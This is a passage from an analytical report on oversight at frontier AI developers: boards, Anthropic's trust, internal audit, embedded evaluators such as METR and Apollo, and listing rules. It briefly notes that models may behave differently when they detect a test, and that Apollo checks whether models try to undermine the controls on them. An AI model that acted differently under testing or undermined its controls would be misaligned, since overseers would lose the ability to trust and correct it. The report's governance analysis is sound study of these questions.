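Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, but did not require the trust's consent. The trustees did not object publicly, and outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the change, argued for a stronger version or considered it a matter for management. Their silence is a serious gap in the public record, because dropping the pledge was arguably the most important safety decision Anthropic has made since it created the trust.

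### Weak overseers or quiet influence?

These events can be read as evidence that the overseers are weak. OpenAI's directors used their greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, once. The attempt failed, and three of the four directors who voted for it lost their seats. Management announced every pause in 2026. Anthropic's trust has elected directors but has never publicly opposed the company. Drawing on their experience as OpenAI directors, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that without external oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", as TIME reported.

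Directors and trustees may instead do most of their work in private. A chief executive who expects a committee to block a model may withdraw it first, so the committee never has to vote. Directors may also prefer to ask for a delay privately, since a public dispute could frighten customers and staff. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to disclose so little.

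This second reading can explain any lack of evidence. The public record would look the same whether the trustees had done nothing since 2023 or had intervened every month. The reading therefore needs support from cases in which outsiders could see what had happened in private.

Zico Kolter's testimony in Musk's suit about delayed releases suggests that his committee has influenced OpenAI quietly. Even Not For Private Gain, usually a critic of the company, treats the testimony as evidence that the committee had used its authority. The public would probably not have learned of the delays without the suit. The committee's power is also easier to use than that of the 2023 board. A delay of a few weeks does not threaten employees' shares or lead Microsoft to offer them all jobs, so the committee can insist on one without starting a revolt.

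But the committee can only use quiet influence on things it knows about. In May and June 2026, it could hardly have urged caution about a message board that even the leaders responsible for incidents were unaware of. The committee probably has some influence over releases, which come to it at a predictable point, and much less over internal tests. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the incident. If so, the committee had also lost one group of people who might have told it about the message board.

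There is even less evidence about Anthropic's trust. Kolter testified publicly about his committee's work, but no trustee has done so about the trust's. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trustees may have good judgment and considerable influence, but outsiders have no reason yet to count on either.

Both companies could publish figures that would make the question easier to answer without helping hackers or competitors. OpenAI could state in its yearly report on the mission how often the committee asked for a delay, how often management agreed, and how many days passed between each serious incident and the committee's first briefing. Anthropic could publish the same figures for its trust and for its safety and risk committee.

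## How much internal audit the companies have built

Internal auditors could tell directors and trustees about problems that managers fail to pass on. Alphabet has an internal audit department, but there is little public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has auditors who check AI safeguards and report to the board. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that the independent checks at frontier developers were mostly security certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects data, and tests of models by outside groups. They found little evidence that anyone independent checked how the companies were governed or whether staff followed the safety frameworks.

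Critics who stress the influence of money would expect roughly this, since customers have more reason to ask about their own data than about a weapons filter.

### Who checks the safeguards

| Company | Main checks inside the company | Who receives the results | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive, then the Foundation's safety committee | Test results published with each major model |
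| Anthropic | The Frontier Red Team and the staff who write risk reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the trust | Risk reports and some outside reviews of them |
| Google DeepMind | Two safety councils and the Launch Review forum | Managers | Test results and summaries |
| Alphabet, its owner | An internal audit department | The board's Audit Committee | The committee's charter, which does not mention AI |

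OpenAI has made its commitment to outside checks more conditional. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results and safeguards. In the April 2025 version, it promises outside testing of dangerous abilities only if it thinks a release warrants it and if suitable testers are available. Neither version provides for an internal audit team. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, but this depends on them noticing the violations.

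Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. In 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Because Kaplan was a senior manager, his review could not count as internal audit.

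The managers' authority has one exception. Sharma reports that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to release a risky model mainly because rivals' models already pose a similar danger. This gives the trustees a veto in the type of case where competition is most likely to distort managers' judgment.

Anthropic has at least planned something close to an internal audit. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised a yearly outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, and more frequent internal reviews. It didn't say which team would do the internal reviews. The outside review covered only procedures, so Anthropic could pass it even if a safeguard didn't work, as long as staff operated the safeguard correctly.

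Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. He thinks Anthropic is good at writing rules and explaining its decisions, but that companies often hide their failures. He also points to three warnings in its prospectus: models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, Anthropic's monitoring does not cover every use of its models, and the company may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Auditors could do little about the first problem without AI specialists. The second is much easier. They could list every place where Claude runs, mark the ones without monitoring, and tell the board whether the number of unmonitored places was falling.

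Of the three companies, Google DeepMind could most easily get a proper internal audit, because its parent, Alphabet, already employs internal auditors. It is unclear whether their yearly audit plan covers Gemini's safeguards.

Most companies keep internal audit reports private, partly because staff speak more freely when they don't expect their words to be published, so none of the three developers can be faulted for that alone. But a developer could publish a list of the safeguards its auditors had examined and the number of serious findings still open, without explaining how to get around any of the safeguards.

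Meta and xAI offer useful contrasts. Although Meta is an ordinary corporation under one founder's control, it has had independent assurance on privacy for years because a regulator required it. After Meta's privacy scandals, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made it create an independent privacy committee of directors and hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers. xAI has no trust or nonprofit to protect its mission, but it signed the code's safety chapter, which asks companies to assign someone to give the board assurance about severe risks.

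### What a stock market listing requires

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, which must give managers and the audit committee regular assessments of risk management and internal controls. A newly listed company has a year to set one up and can outsource the work, though not to the firm that audits its accounts. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 according to Khaleej Times, has no such rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected, many of them because of the cost.

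Alphabet and Meta are also on Nasdaq and have internal auditors anyway, because American law makes it hard for a large listed company to manage without them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers must assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at large companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion. Internal auditors often do much of the testing. Newly listed companies get time to prepare, so Anthropic should first have to publish these assessments in early 2028, with its annual report for 2027. Anthropic is not an "emerging growth company", according to the cover of its prospectus. That status would have excused it from the outside auditor's opinion for up to five years.

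Anthropic therefore has good reason to build an audit team, though mainly to check its finances. Most of its customers pay according to how much they use Claude, so auditors will want to know whether the company's systems record that use and bill for it correctly. The law does not require them to check whether staff read the alerts when customers try to misuse the model. Even the New York Stock Exchange's rule, which covers risk management in general, does not list the risks that auditors must examine.

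Still, a financial audit team would make it easier to start auditing safeguards, because its members would already know how to obtain logs, test a sample and take an unwelcome finding to the audit committee. The directors could add one AI safeguard to the yearly audit plan and hire a specialist to help.

OpenAI is private, so neither exchange's rules apply to it, and its agreement with California does not require an internal audit team. If OpenAI listed its shares, it would probably build a financial audit team, like any company of its size.

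### What experts and raters have found

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the companies should do. The 51 who replied could choose from a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, or say they didn't know. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports that 86% supported an internal audit team. Support was 98% both for outside audits of models and for tests of dangerous abilities.

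The respondents may have been keener on such measures than the 41 people who did not reply, whose views are unknown. About 44 respondents supported internal audit, which is 48% of everyone invited. The statements also mentioned no drawbacks, and it is easier to agree that a company should have auditors when you aren't asked how long a delay you would accept.

Survey respondents from AGI companies agreed with the statements more, on average, than those from universities or civil society. If the companies have been slow to adopt internal audit, opposition among their safety experts is probably not the reason. However, those experts do not control the budget, and they answered more than three years ago.

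Newer ratings cover what companies do or promise. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, asked eight experts to grade developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The ranking seems to favour companies with special structures, but the institute counts structure and legal mandate towards the governance grade, so this result is partly built into the index. A company can also earn a good grade for its whistleblowing policy without employing any internal auditors.

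*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more useful here because it scores specific risk management practices, including audit. Its 65 criteria come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would still score only 52%, though that is well above any existing framework's score. Competitive pressure is a weak reason to reject these practices, because at least one rival has already adopted each of them.

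These scores measure written frameworks, so a company can score too low if it keeps good work private, or too high if its staff ignore its promises. An internal auditor would be well placed to find out which is happening.

### OpenAI's closed teams and its call for audits

OpenAI has closed four safety teams (Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness) in about two years, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a report by critics of the company. The *Report Card* wrongly dates all four closures to after the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024.

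Superalignment looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and Preparedness tested models for dangerous abilities. In the three lines model, this work belongs to the first two lines. None of these teams did internal audit, which is the third. A company can close such a team and still continue the work, since the staff may do the same job elsewhere in the company.

The closures are a problem if nobody checks who has taken over each duty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework stayed in force after the company closed the Preparedness team. An internal auditor would have asked who was now responsible for each task in the framework and told the board about any gaps.

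After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom asking for stronger safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the company's own reforms remain voluntary. OpenAI can fairly reply that a law would also bind its rivals, but it doesn't need a law to set up an internal audit team.

Investigations may make managers more nervous about written findings. On 14 October 2026, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards.

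### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved faster on embedded evaluators. Apollo Research, which does such work and so has an interest in promoting it, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to mostly test finished models shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use.

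The two best-documented arrangements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to what the assessment needs |
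| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety itself. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can publicly dispute the removal without revealing the removed information.

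Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. CNA also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's final terms with METR are good, but evaluators evidently had to bargain for them.

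OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, choosing METR, Transluce and Goodfire as well as Apollo. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

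In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet this promise. He thinks it may still satisfy the weaker commitment OpenAI made in the White House Accord. Both conclusions seem right. The assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, but employees can talk to colleagues without asking.

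The terms do protect Apollo Research's right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the agreement. If Apollo lacked this right, OpenAI could advertise the assessment without readers knowing what the assessors had been unable to see.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has itself disclosed the social ties. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and the right to publish without approval answers part of his complaint, since expelling evaluators who had just criticised it would embarrass Anthropic.

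Whether METR and Apollo have too few staff depends on the job. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September. That is nearly 900 for each of METR's six evaluators, but those six have about 1,320 working days a year between them, enough for 13 to 16 audits of the length in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan. That would be a respectable start if METR did nothing else, but it also has to assess the models. Apollo's six people have about 440 working days in four months, enough for four or five such audits.

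Gyges is more convincing about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors. Evaluators also cannot replace internal auditors, who work for the board all year and can follow up on a finding until someone has fixed the problem. The two would work well together. For example, METR could publish a finding about Anthropic's monitoring, and internal auditors could check three months later whether the fix had worked.

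Both companies link their evaluators to the accord, whose signatories also agreed to form an internal team by 31 December 2026 to check that controls work. Hiring METR or Apollo does not meet this commitment because both are outside organizations.

### Does structure predict adoption?

Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, has the best-documented internal audit department, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which have special structures, have announced the most detailed plans for embedded evaluators. Someone could therefore argue either that structure matters or that it doesn't by citing only one of these facts.

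Even a perfect match between corporate structure and internal audit would prove little with so few companies. If the two were unrelated, ranking the three companies by how well their structures protect the mission would still give the same order as ranking them by internal audit one time in six. Adding Meta and xAI helps a little. Anthropic and OpenAI received the two best grades of the five in the *AI Safety Index*, but any particular pair would come top by chance one time in ten.

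The companies also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of corporate structure. Alphabet is much older than the other two and has been listed since 2004, which probably explains its audit department better than its lack of a trust does. Founders who worry about AI may choose both an unusual structure and outside evaluators, so the structure may not be the reason a company uses evaluators.

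Following one company over time does not solve the problem. The revenue figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

| Year | Anthropic's revenue | Change in who controls it | Change in safety oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | It announces the trust | It promises to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2024 | $386 million | The trust elects one of five directors | It promises yearly outside reviews of compliance |
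| 2025 | $4.59 billion | The trust adds Reed Hastings to the board | METR reviews one of its risk reports |
| 2026 | $16.29 billion in the first half | The founders get Class F as the company lists in November | It drops the promise to pause and gives METR employee-like access |

Anthropic's revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, while the trust gained power and the models became more dangerous. In 2026, the company weakened one check and strengthened another within eight months. If it sets up an audit team for safeguards in 2027, the trust could be the cause, but so could the listing, the accord, European rules, or the industry's scare in July.

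The accord's deadline offers a somewhat better comparison, because six companies with different structures have promised the same kind of team by the same date. Useful evidence will include who can dismiss each team's head and whether the head can speak to directors alone. If only OpenAI and Anthropic gave their teams real independence, that would be suggestive, because the chance of picking that pair at random from the six is one in 15. However, Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it is not a close match for the others.

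Evidence about how a company made its decision would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. If testimony or board minutes showed that Anthropic's trustees had insisted on an audit team while managers resisted, we would have good reason to credit the trust for the team, even from a single case.
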